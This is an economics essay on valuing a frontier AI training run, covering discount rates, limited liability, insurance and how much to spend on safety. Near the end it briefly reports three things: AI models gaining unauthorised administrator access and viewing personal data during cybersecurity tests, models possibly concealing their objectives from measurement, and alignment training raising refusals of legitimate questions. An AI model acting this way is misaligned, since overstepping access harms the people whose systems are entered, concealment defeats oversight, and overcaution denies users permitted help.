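Mines and nuclear power stations have cash flows of this kind, because their owners must pay for clean-up or decommissioning after the revenue ends. The final cost can give a project two internal rates of return (IRRs), as in Welch's clean-up example, because a project can have as many IRRs as its cash flows have changes of sign. Beedles's project has IRRs of 10% and 20%. The training run has a single IRR of about 38% when the company leaves out the expected harm, and two IRRs, of about 10% and 32%, when the company includes it.

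A company with a 15% hurdle rate would reject the run if its spreadsheet returned the lower rate of return and accept it if the spreadsheet returned the higher one. Gormsen and Huber list multiple rates of return among the cases in which the hurdle test and the NPV rule can disagree, and Wood notes that companies usually use IRR despite textbook advice. Calculating NPV removes the ambiguity, but the NPV is positive only at discount rates between the two, so under the NPV rule the run is a bad investment for a patient company and a good one for a fairly impatient company.

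That makes more sense if the run is partly a loan. The company receives money in years 1 and 2 and, on average, gives up $10 billion in year 10. Lenders want a high rate and borrowers want a low one, as Kastro and Kulakov emphasise, so a single rate can't be a demanding test of both halves of the project. A 15% hurdle is strict about the $10 billion the company invests but lenient about the harm, because at that rate any debt growing at less than 15% a year looks cheap.

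### Putting the harm in the cash flows

The most basic fix is to estimate the probability of harm and include the expected loss in the forecast for the year it would occur. Changing the discount rate can't make up for leaving that loss out. But including it only makes the forecast a true average, which Damodaran (2011) argues is not an adjustment for risk in the financial sense. The company still has to decide how much worse an uncertain outcome that averages $10 billion is than a certain $10 billion.

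It can do this by discounting the harm at a separate rate. If the receipts are still discounted at 15% and the harm is discounted at 5%, which is close to the riskless rate, the run's NPV is −$3.1 billion. Raising the hurdle rate on the receipts now makes the test stricter, because it no longer reduces the present value of the harm.

Finance scholars have argued for decades about whether costs should be discounted at a lower rate. Ariel (1998), in *Risk Adjusted Discount Rates and the Present Value of Risky Costs*, argues that being a cost is not in itself a reason for a lower rate, because one company's cost is another's revenue. Suppose company A owes company B an uncertain payment, and A values the debt at more than B values the claim. A trader could charge A to take over the debt, buy the claim from B for less, and keep the difference. Competition between traders should push the two values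 together.

Kastro and Kulakov reject this argument on the ground that a deal has one price from the start, so there is nothing for the trader to collect. They propose instead that a premium on risky receipts should have a matching reduction for risky losses. If rf is the riskless rate and p is the premium, the reduction is:

p × (1 + rf) / (1 + rf + 2p)

With a riskless rate of 4% and a premium of 11 percentage points, the reduction is about 9 points, which makes the rate for losses −5.1%. Discounting the expected harm of $10 billion at this rate for ten years would give a present value of $16.8 billion. The formula assumes that outcomes are spread evenly around the average over a single period, which poorly describes a 1% chance of a huge loss. Gallagher and Zumwalt (1991), in *Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates Revisited*, also warn that small changes in a negative rate can change present value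 greatly. Moving from −5% to −6% would add another $1.9 billion to the harm.

Ariel seems right that calling something a cost doesn't settle its discount rate. For example, a high rate is reasonable for a company's profit-sharing payments to staff, because this risky cost shrinks in a recession, when money is short. The trading argument is less persuasive for a catastrophe, since nobody can readily buy and sell a $1,000 billion loss. Even where the argument applies, it requires only that both sides use the same rate, not that the rate be 15%.

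Beedles's remedy was to replace each uncertain amount with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a decision-maker would consider equally good or bad. Because this amount already reflects the risk, the company discounts it at the riskless rate. Discounting an $8 billion receipt at 15% is the same as replacing it with a guaranteed $7.2 billion in year 1, or $6.5 billion in year 2, and discounting at 4%. For a loss, the adjustment increases the amount. If the company would agree to pay a guaranteed $15 billion in year 10 to eliminate the 1% chance of catastrophe, that payment is worth $10.1 billion today and the run's NPV is −$7.1 billion.

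Kastro and Kulakov say that specialists consider this method more correct in theory but that most companies still adjust the rate. The $15 billion in the example is invented, and a real company would struggle to choose a figure. But someone would have to write it down and defend it, and colleagues could argue that it was too low. A few extra points on a hurdle rate are much harder to challenge, because nobody can tell what assumptions about the catastrophe they reflect.

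### Losses that come when everyone is poorer

A project's beta, its exposure to market risk, can be negative. People buy fire insurance despite its poor average return because it pays out when they need the money. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025) gives public examples, such as stronger building standards in earthquake zones and extra capacity to treat patients in a pandemic. Their benefits come in bad times, so they should be discounted at a rate below the riskless one. A loss that comes in bad times should be discounted at a low rate for the same reason, which makes it count for more.

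Suppose the catastrophe in the example cuts everyone's consumption by 10%, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 over the cube of consumption (a relative risk aversion of 3). Each dollar lost in the catastrophe then matters about 1/0.9³, or 1.37, times as much as a dollar lost in normal times. The certainty equivalent of the $10 billion expected harm is therefore $13.7 billion, which is worth $9.3 billion today at a 4% discount rate. The company would get the same value by discounting the $10 billion at about 0.8%.

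Most governments use one discount rate for every project, whatever its beta. France is the exception, according to Gollier. It requires evaluators to use a riskless rate of 1.2% after inflation plus beta times 2%, so a benefit with a beta of −1 would get a rate of −0.8%. In Gollier's model, if everyone uses the average cost of capital as a single discount rate, the harm is equivalent to losing about 15% of global wealth. This result concerns investment in general and depends on calibrating the model to include rare economic disasters.

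An AI catastrophe might not have a negative beta, however. Gollier cites work on a climate model in which climate damage has a beta close to 1, because a richer world emits more and has more to lose. AI could follow the same pattern if the most dangerous models arrive after AI has made people much richer. A $1,000 billion loss might then still leave people better off than they are today. The case for a discount rate below the riskless rate is strongest for a catastrophe large enough to outweigh those gains.

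### The hazard rate as part of the discount rate

In one situation a catastrophe really does work like an addition to the discount rate. Suppose a company earns an income of c a year for as long as no catastrophe happens, and that the hazard rate h is constant. The chance that the income is still arriving after t years is e^(−ht). Discounting multiplies each payment by a further e^(−rt), so the value of the whole stream is:

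Value = ∫₀^∞ c × e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) dt = c/(r + h)

Danger has the same effect as impatience here, because the company may not be there to receive a later payment.

If the company in the example instead earned $8 billion a year indefinitely, its income at a 15% discount rate would be worth $53.3 billion with no hazard and $50.0 billion with a hazard of 1% a year. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate accounts for that hazard exactly, and adding 15 points would be right only if the hazard were 15% a year.

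But this covers only the income that the company would lose. If the catastrophe also causes harm of D, the expected harm is hD for each year that the company survives, and the formula becomes:

Value = (c − hD)/(r + h)

With D at $1,000 billion and h at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, which is more than the company earns. The value is −$12.5 billion, but it would be −$6.5 billion if the company doubled its discount rate to 30%. The higher rate roughly halves the apparent loss without making the business any safer. In the original example, a higher rate turned a loss into a gain, but it can't do that here because the income and the danger continue together.

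Adding h to the discount rate is enough if the hazard comes from other companies and would be the same whatever this one did. But if a training run raises the hazard, the company should count the increase as a cost of that run. An increase from 1% to 2% a year would reduce the value of the $8 billion income by $2.9 billion, before counting harm to other people.

### Growiec and Prettner's paradox

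If danger makes the future count for less, it could also weaken the case for preventing the danger. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) develops this argument as applied to the risk of human extinction. In its model, each year a person might die and humanity might go extinct, and a selfish person treats the two risks alike. If the annual chance of death is 1% and the annual chance of extinction is 0.5% (invented figures), that person discounts the future at about 1.5% a year.

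Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves is more patient. When births replace deaths and the family stays the same size, the 1% for individual deaths drops out of the discount rate, because someone in the family will still be there to enjoy what it saves. The 0.5% for extinction remains, because no family would be left. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more. Investments that pay off slowly then look worse, including investments in preventing extinction.

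They allow one exception, which is that people who believe a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. This is a large exception, because anyone who pays for safety research presumably thinks it has some chance of working. The model also derives only discount rates and does not include a choice of how much to spend on prevention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two economists, does consider that choice. It finds that a planner acting for society would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the low end of experts' estimates of the risk.

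The formula c/(r + h) helps show when the paradox applies. With the same income of $8 billion a year, now discounted at 5%, cutting the hazard from 2% to 1% a year is worth $19.0 billion. Cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth only $1.3 billion, because the income probably won't last long either way. This is the paradox, and it appears even though the measure works perfectly. But halving the hazard from 20% to 10% is worth $21.3 billion, slightly more than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Greater danger therefore weakens the case for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk much more than the case for one that removes a fixed share of it.

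## Catastrophic harm and how much of it the company pays for

The calculations so far have counted all the expected harm of the training run as a cost to the company, which overstates what its shareholders would pay. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but courts rarely make them pay its remaining debts from their own savings. Any harm beyond what the company is worth therefore falls on somebody else.

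### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose the company in the example is worth $200 billion (again an illustrative figure) and will still be worth that in year 10. A catastrophe would cause $1,000 billion of harm, but the owners would lose only $200 billion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, their expected loss is $2 billion, or $1.2 billion today at a 5% discount rate. With the receipts still discounted at 15%, the run is worth +$1.8 billion to them. If they had to pay for the whole harm, it would be worth −$3.1 billion.

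Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay the damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility could lose at most $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that does more harm than good, and then spend too little on safety.

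In the model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society is best off with the level of care that minimises x + p(x)h. A company that is liable for all the harm it causes, but can pay only y, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes too little care, because preventing an accident saves it only y, not the full harm h. In the running example, a measure that halved the chance of catastrophe would save society $3.1 billion in today's money but save the owners only $0.6 billion, so they would turn it down at a price of $2 billion.

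The owners' verdict on the run depends on how much they have to lose:

| Value of the company | Owners' expected loss, in today's money | NPV to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.3 billion | +$2.7 billion |
| $200 billion | $1.2 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| $490 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.0 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $6.1 billion | −$3.1 billion |

A company worth more than about $490 billion would reject the run, and one worth less would accept it. Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion at the end of November, so its owners would have enough at stake to count all of the harm in the example.

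Victims could not collect anything like that amount, however, because most of the value of a fast-growing company is profit that investors expect it to earn later, and a catastrophe might destroy those prospects. Mowshowitz calculates from the October prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. The owners might therefore lose a trillion dollars while the victims received a small fraction of that amount. Because the owners' loss is what discourages a dangerous run, a large company can have a strong reason to be careful and still be unable to compensate the people it harms.

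Companies can also reduce what they have to lose by paying out cash as dividends, putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets, or borrowing from lenders who have first claim on their property. And they avoid paying for many smaller harms because nobody makes them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not how the company's products could hurt everyone else. One of the column's examples of harm from AI is a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. Such losses are far too small to bankrupt an AI company, but the people who suffer them may be unable to prove who was responsible.

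### Benefits the company doesn't keep

Much of the benefit from a company's models also goes to others. If a customer pays $20 for a model's help with a job that would otherwise have cost $200, the customer gains $180. Competitors who learn from the model's design gain as well.

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The 2.2% consists of profits above a normal return on capital, so it is roughly comparable to an NPV. If the run's +$3.0 billion were 2.2% of its total benefit, people outside the company would gain about $134 billion.

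That would be many times more than enough to make the run worthwhile for society. With the whole harm included, the run has an NPV of −$3.1 billion, so uncaptured gains above $3.1 billion in today's money would make its social NPV positive. It would still be positive if the company kept almost half of the total benefit. If the company kept the share Nordhaus estimated, it would be positive even with a 22% chance of catastrophe.

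An average over half a century of inventions is too weak a basis for a result that permissive. The relevant benefit is what the world would lose if this company didn't train this model. If a rival were about to release an equally good model, training this one would give society only a few months' extra use. Some of the company's receipts may also come at its rivals' expense. If half of the $8 billion a year replaced rivals' profits, the run would be worth −$3.5 billion to society before counting either the harm or customers' gains.

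A company that relies on private NPV can therefore accept a run that is bad for society or reject one that is good for it. The $200 billion company would accept the original run even if outsiders gained less than $3.1 billion, which would make the run a net loss for society. If receipts were instead $5 billion a year and outsiders gained $20 billion, the company would reject the run because the run's private NPV would be −$1.9 billion even without the harm. The run would still be worth $12.0 billion to society after subtracting the whole harm.

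### How deaths enter the sum

Government agencies include deaths in cost-benefit calculations by using the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and economists estimate it mainly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, in 2024 prices. That is the total if 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which would prevent one death on average.

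At that value, the example's $1,000 billion of harm is equivalent to about 73,000 deaths with no other damage. A 1% chance of that harm means 730 expected deaths, or a risk of about 2 in a million for each person if it is spread evenly over the US population. The method was designed to value small changes in risk like this one.

A 1% chance of human extinction differs because everyone alive faces a 1% chance of death. The same multiplication gives $137,000 per person, which most people in the world could not pay. They might also refuse to accept the risk for that sum, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $13.7 million. For tiny risks, the amount people would pay to avoid a danger is close to the amount they would demand to accept it. For large risks the two amounts can be very different, so the answer depends on whether people have to pay to avoid the risk or the company has to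 pay them to accept it. Wages in dangerous jobs also reflect only how people value their own survival in a world that continues after they die, so they can't be used to estimate the value of the world continuing.

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it the first company in modern history to give such an extreme warning in a share offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, not a single training run.

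In the owners' NPV, human extinction costs the same as bankruptcy, because either one wipes out the $200 billion that the company is worth and the cash flows don't include the owners' own lives. A lawsuit couldn't make the company pay for extinction afterwards, since no one would be alive to file it. Proposals to make companies pay for such risks therefore have to charge the companies before the catastrophe happens.

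### Strict liability

Under negligence, a company owes damages only if the injured people show that it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. If nobody knows how to reduce the example's 1% chance, a company that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing under negligence, but strict liability would give it a reason to consider whether to start the run at all.

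The main objection is that strict liability doesn't increase what a company is able to pay. Shavell finds that negligence can make a judgment-proof company more careful than strict liability does. If damages are the owners' only loss, the measure that halves the chance of catastrophe saves them $0.6 billion under strict liability. Under negligence, it saves them the full $1.2 billion if courts regard it as the required level of care, because a company that adopts it owes nothing when a catastrophe happens anyway.

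*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking for precautions that cost money, as most safety work does. Spending on safety leaves less for victims to collect, so the spending is cheaper for owners who expect to lose everything in an accident. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect is weaker when accidents are unlikely. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the effect would save the owners about a cent per dollar spent, so the earlier ranking probably holds in the example.

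Even when a company can pay, strict liability charges it for the harm it does without rewarding it for the benefits it doesn't capture. A company worth $1,000 billion would reject the run because its net present value is −$3.1 billion, even if customers stood to gain $20 billion from it. A government that wanted the right decision would have to subsidise the uncaptured benefits as well as charge for the harm, and it would need to estimate both.

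### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. The paper calls for punitive damages, payments beyond the victims' losses, in smaller cases that a company can afford. If an accident shows that the company was also running an uninsurable risk, one of harm too large for victims to collect compensation, the court would make it pay for that risk too.

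In the running example, the company cannot pay for $800 billion of the harm. A 1% chance of that unpaid harm in year 10 has a present value of $4.9 billion. Suppose the weaknesses that could cause the catastrophe also create a 10% chance of a smaller accident in year 2. Punitive damages of about $54 billion after the smaller accident would have an expected cost to the company of the same $4.9 billion in today's money. The company would then face the full expected harm when it decided whether to start the run.

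This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the chance of one were below about 2.7%, the damages would have to exceed $200 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first.

Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. A filter that halved the number of these accidents but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged would save the company about $2.5 billion in expected punitive damages. Weil concedes the point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks rise and fall together. A company would then pay little for accidents it can prevent without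 reducing the risk of catastrophe, and a great deal for those it can make rarer only by reducing that risk too.

That is the right adjustment in theory, but a court would have to estimate the connection between an actual accident and a catastrophe that has never happened. Mills reports a case that shows the difficulty, in which Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Juries might disagree about whether this was a near miss with a system that was escaping control or an ordinary security breach that warranted a small settlement.

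Current US law would not allow awards of the necessary size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, the example would require a punitive award of 54 times the compensation. Weil wants legislators or courts to loosen the limits, and argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. The article is a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law (the law of compensation for harm) mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. Their doubts about how much liability can do seem justified for a risk that might give no warning.

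### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a company pay for a possible disaster in advance, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could be liable for $100,000. If that person bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. For the company in the running example, the share would be 80%.

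A government could make the company buy insurance for the $800 billion it can't pay. If insurers charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be worth $4.9 billion today and the run's NPV would fall to −$3.1 billion, the same as if the company were liable for everything and could pay. Requiring more than about $290 billion of insurance would be enough to make the NPV negative and change the decision. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a version in which the required insurance grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

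Insurance can make companies more or less careful, depending on what insurers can observe. If insurers can see that the company has halved the chance of catastrophe, they can halve the premium. The company would save $2.5 billion on the premium and $0.6 billion on its own expected loss, which together equal the $3.1 billion saving to society. If insurers can't observe the company's precautions, the premium stays the same and an insured company has less reason to take them. Judging the safety of a frontier model is hard even for its developer. Anthropic tells investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

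An insurer that covers a whole industry also gains from safety measures that a single company would neglect. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses near it, so a company that insures the whole street has a reason to pay for the work even if the homeowner doesn't. Similarly, an insurer with several AI companies as customers could benefit from research that makes all their models safer.

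But cover on this scale may not exist. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company also doubts insurers' expertise. Companies have reason to word such warnings broadly, since telling investors what could go wrong protects them from lawsuits, but the size of the industry supports this one. The broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at about $700 billion at the end of 2024. One $800 billion claim would exhaust it, and reinsurers also need that capital for hurricanes and earthquakes.

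*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already had a loss its insurance didn't fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers are also becoming less willing to cover AI at all. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build up a market for AI insurance, which could help with accidents costing billions of dollars. For a catastrophe, the government would probably have to be the insurer, and taxpayers would then bear the risk unless the government charged the companies a realistic premium.

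### Posted collateral

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require a company to deposit money before it starts a dangerous training run. The government would return the money if no harm occurred. Mining companies in the United States post bonds in this way to guarantee that someone will pay to restore the land. A deposit doesn't depend on an insurer's judgment, and it remains available even if the company has closed by year 10 or paid out its cash to shareholders.

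The main objection is the cost of tying up so much money. Suppose the company deposits $10 billion for ten years and earns the riskless rate of 4% on it. If the company discounts the interest and the returned deposit at its 15% hurdle rate, the deposit counts as a cost of $5.5 billion, enough to turn the run's +$3.0 billion into a loss. Yet the deposit would cover only 1% of the harm. The deposit costs nothing if it is discounted at the riskless rate, because it earns the same return as any other safe investment. The real cost would be low if the company could readily raise more money by selling shares, and high if it had to cancel other projects.

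Lawmakers could avoid tying up cash by requiring only that a company hold a minimum amount of assets before it trains a frontier model. Shavell's later paper shows that such a requirement keeps out the companies with the least to lose, which would also take the least care. The requirement also keeps out some useful activity, because a company may be able to pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. In the example, a company could afford a charge of $6.1 billion without owning anything close to $1,000 billion. A rule strict enough to guarantee full compensation would leave frontier AI to the world's few largest companies, and even they could not compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe.

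## Safety work as an investment

Liability, insurance and deposits are meant to give a company a reason to spend money on safety. How much it should spend depends on what safety work returns. Since the work usually has no receipts of its own, its return is the change it makes to the value of everything the company does with AI:

Return on safety work = value of all the company's models with the work − their value without it

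Safety work can raise that value by lowering expected harm, preventing incidents and product withdrawals, and attracting or keeping customers and staff. It takes money and computing power, and it may delay the company's models.

### A $1 billion safety programme

In the running example, with the harm discounted at 5%, halving the 1% chance of catastrophe saves society $3.1 billion but the owners of the $200 billion company only $0.6 billion. If a programme that does this costs $1 billion now (an invented figure, like the others), society gains $2.1 billion and the owners lose $0.4 billion.

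| The company's plan | NPV to the owners | NPV counting all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.0 billion | $0.0 billion |
| Safety programme only | −$1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Training run only | +$1.8 billion | −$3.1 billion |
| Both | +$1.4 billion | −$1.1 billion |

(The last column leaves out customers' gains.)

A planner who judged the safety programme and the training run separately by their value to society would accept the programme, at +$2.1 billion, and reject the run, at −$3.1 billion. The company would then spend $1 billion on safety for a model it never trained. The programme is worth $2.1 billion only if the run goes ahead, and even then the two together lose $1.1 billion unless customers and others gain at least that much. If the programme removed more than about two-thirds of the risk, the two together would be worth doing on the company's receipts alone.

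The programme is worth more if it helps with several models. If the same findings halved the danger of a second, identical run, the owners would save about $1.2 billion and the programme would pay for itself. It is worth less if other safety measures are already in place. If two measures each halve the risk, either one alone would save $3.1 billion, half the expected harm, but both together would save only $4.6 billion because a quarter of the risk would remain.

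Commercial effects could offset the owners' $0.4 billion loss, for example if the run's receipts rose by 3%. Avoiding a 20-day withdrawal in the first year would also offset it, but only if the withdrawal was otherwise certain. The US government's ban on Anthropic's best models in June lasted that long. If the safety work instead delayed a finished model by six weeks while a rival kept to its schedule, the owners' loss would triple to $1.2 billion.

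A company worth more than about $326 billion would pay for the programme even if it brought no commercial benefit, because its owners have more to lose. A smaller company might still approve it if, like Anthropic, it has legal duties to people other than its stockholders.

### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

If $1 billion halves the risk, another $1 billion probably won't remove the rest. The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves a dollar of expected loss. Suppose each further $1 billion halves whatever risk remains:

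| Spending | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Saving to society | Saving to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0.5% | $3.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Second $1 billion | 0.25% | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Third $1 billion | 0.125% | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |

Society does best by spending about $2.1 billion on safety work, and the third billion saves less than it costs. A programme can have a positive NPV and still be too large. Spending $4 billion would save $5.8 billion in total, but the last $2 billion would save only $1.2 billion. The owners do best by spending nothing, because even their first dollar saves them only about 85 cents.

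A company that spends x on safety minimises x + L × e^(−ax), where L is the expected loss in today's money and a measures how quickly spending reduces it. The best amount to spend is ln(aL)/a, or zero if aL is below 1. As a share of the loss, this is ln(aL)/(aL), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the same ceiling applies to spending on information security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends it to controls on AI agents and advises organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm. In the example, the 37% ceiling is about $2.3 billion for society. But the ceiling relies on diminishing returns. A $4 billion project that removed all the risk when finished, and none before that, would cost 65% of the expected loss and still have a net value of $2.1 billion.

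### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks the same question for a whole country. Jones asked in earlier work whether the benefits of AI development justify the risk, and here assumes that development will go ahead.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a period of several years. If x is the amount spent, the risk is:

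δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. The person spends until the wellbeing lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the expected gain from a better chance of survival. Giving up a dollar reduces wellbeing more when less is left, so the amount spent can't exceed the person's income. Multiplying the risk by the value of a life, which Jones puts at $10 million, can give an amount that does.

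In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that part. Jones also gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
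|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The amount worth spending on safety work rises with the risk and with the value of what people would lose. More effective work doesn't always justify more spending, because a smaller amount can remove most of the risk when the work is very effective. If spending does little to reduce the risk, much of it isn't worth it.

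Jones also gives a test for whether to spend anything on safety. It multiplies the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP eliminates, the length of the period in years, and the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best spending is zero, because the first dollar saves less than a dollar. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. The owners of the $200 billion company spend nothing because their first dollar also saves less than a dollar.

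Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

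The averages depend heavily on these ranges, which Jones assumed rather than measured. For instance, Jones draws effectiveness evenly between 0% and 99%, which leaves only about a 1% chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than 1% of the removable risk. A reader who thinks money can do very little about the danger would get a result of zero far more often than a third of the time.

The case for spending more on AI safety than today is stronger than the case for any particular figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes current spending as close to zero per cent of GDP. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), while You puts Anthropic's entire spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". Shulman and Thornley,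 in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the far future.

Companies publish little about what they spend on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate, which covers one week. Even 6% of all Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the third quarter would be about $0.6 billion, and research accounts for only part of that spending. Gan lists more ambitious targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

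### What customers pay for

Customers have a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer damaging mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice would damage the agencies' reputations, so they will pay more for a safer model. The model's supplier can therefore profit from safety work even if nobody holds it responsible for the mistakes.

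But the supplier may spend too little, because it bargains with customers over the price and gets only part of what they save. If it received a subscription fee and half the savings, it would stop investing when its last dollar saved customers $2. The supplier has more reason to invest when it has many customers, since one improvement makes the model safer for all of them. Tsoy reasonably excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster whose cost would fall almost entirely on other people.

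This is a theoretical argument, and evidence of what customers pay is scarce. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked people to judge descriptions of AI companies that differed in five respects, including reliability. Transparency and benevolence had the strongest effects on trust. The participants didn't have to spend money, though, and a company can look transparent and benevolent without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

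Anthropic's sales don't show whether safety spending increases profits either, because customers may choose its models for their ability rather than their safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If Anthropic had good evidence that safety spending increased its profits, it would have had a strong reason to tell investors.

### Effects on capability

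Safety work can also make a model more or less capable. Researchers call a loss of capability the alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies that found such a loss. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In the second, researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more.

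Other results are more favourable. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested the cultural knowledge of 26 models at different stages of training. Alignment training made most of them refuse more of the sensitive questions, but it didn't make them less accurate on the questions they answered. The average score on those questions was about 0.66 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.48 for models without that training. Instruction training also teaches a model how to answer questions, so safety may not explain the improvement. The extra refusals also still inconvenience customers who had a legitimate reason to ask.

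Some safety methods seem to reduce general ability very little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training data had only a marginal effect on general ability, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low safety tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from several kinds of evidence that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

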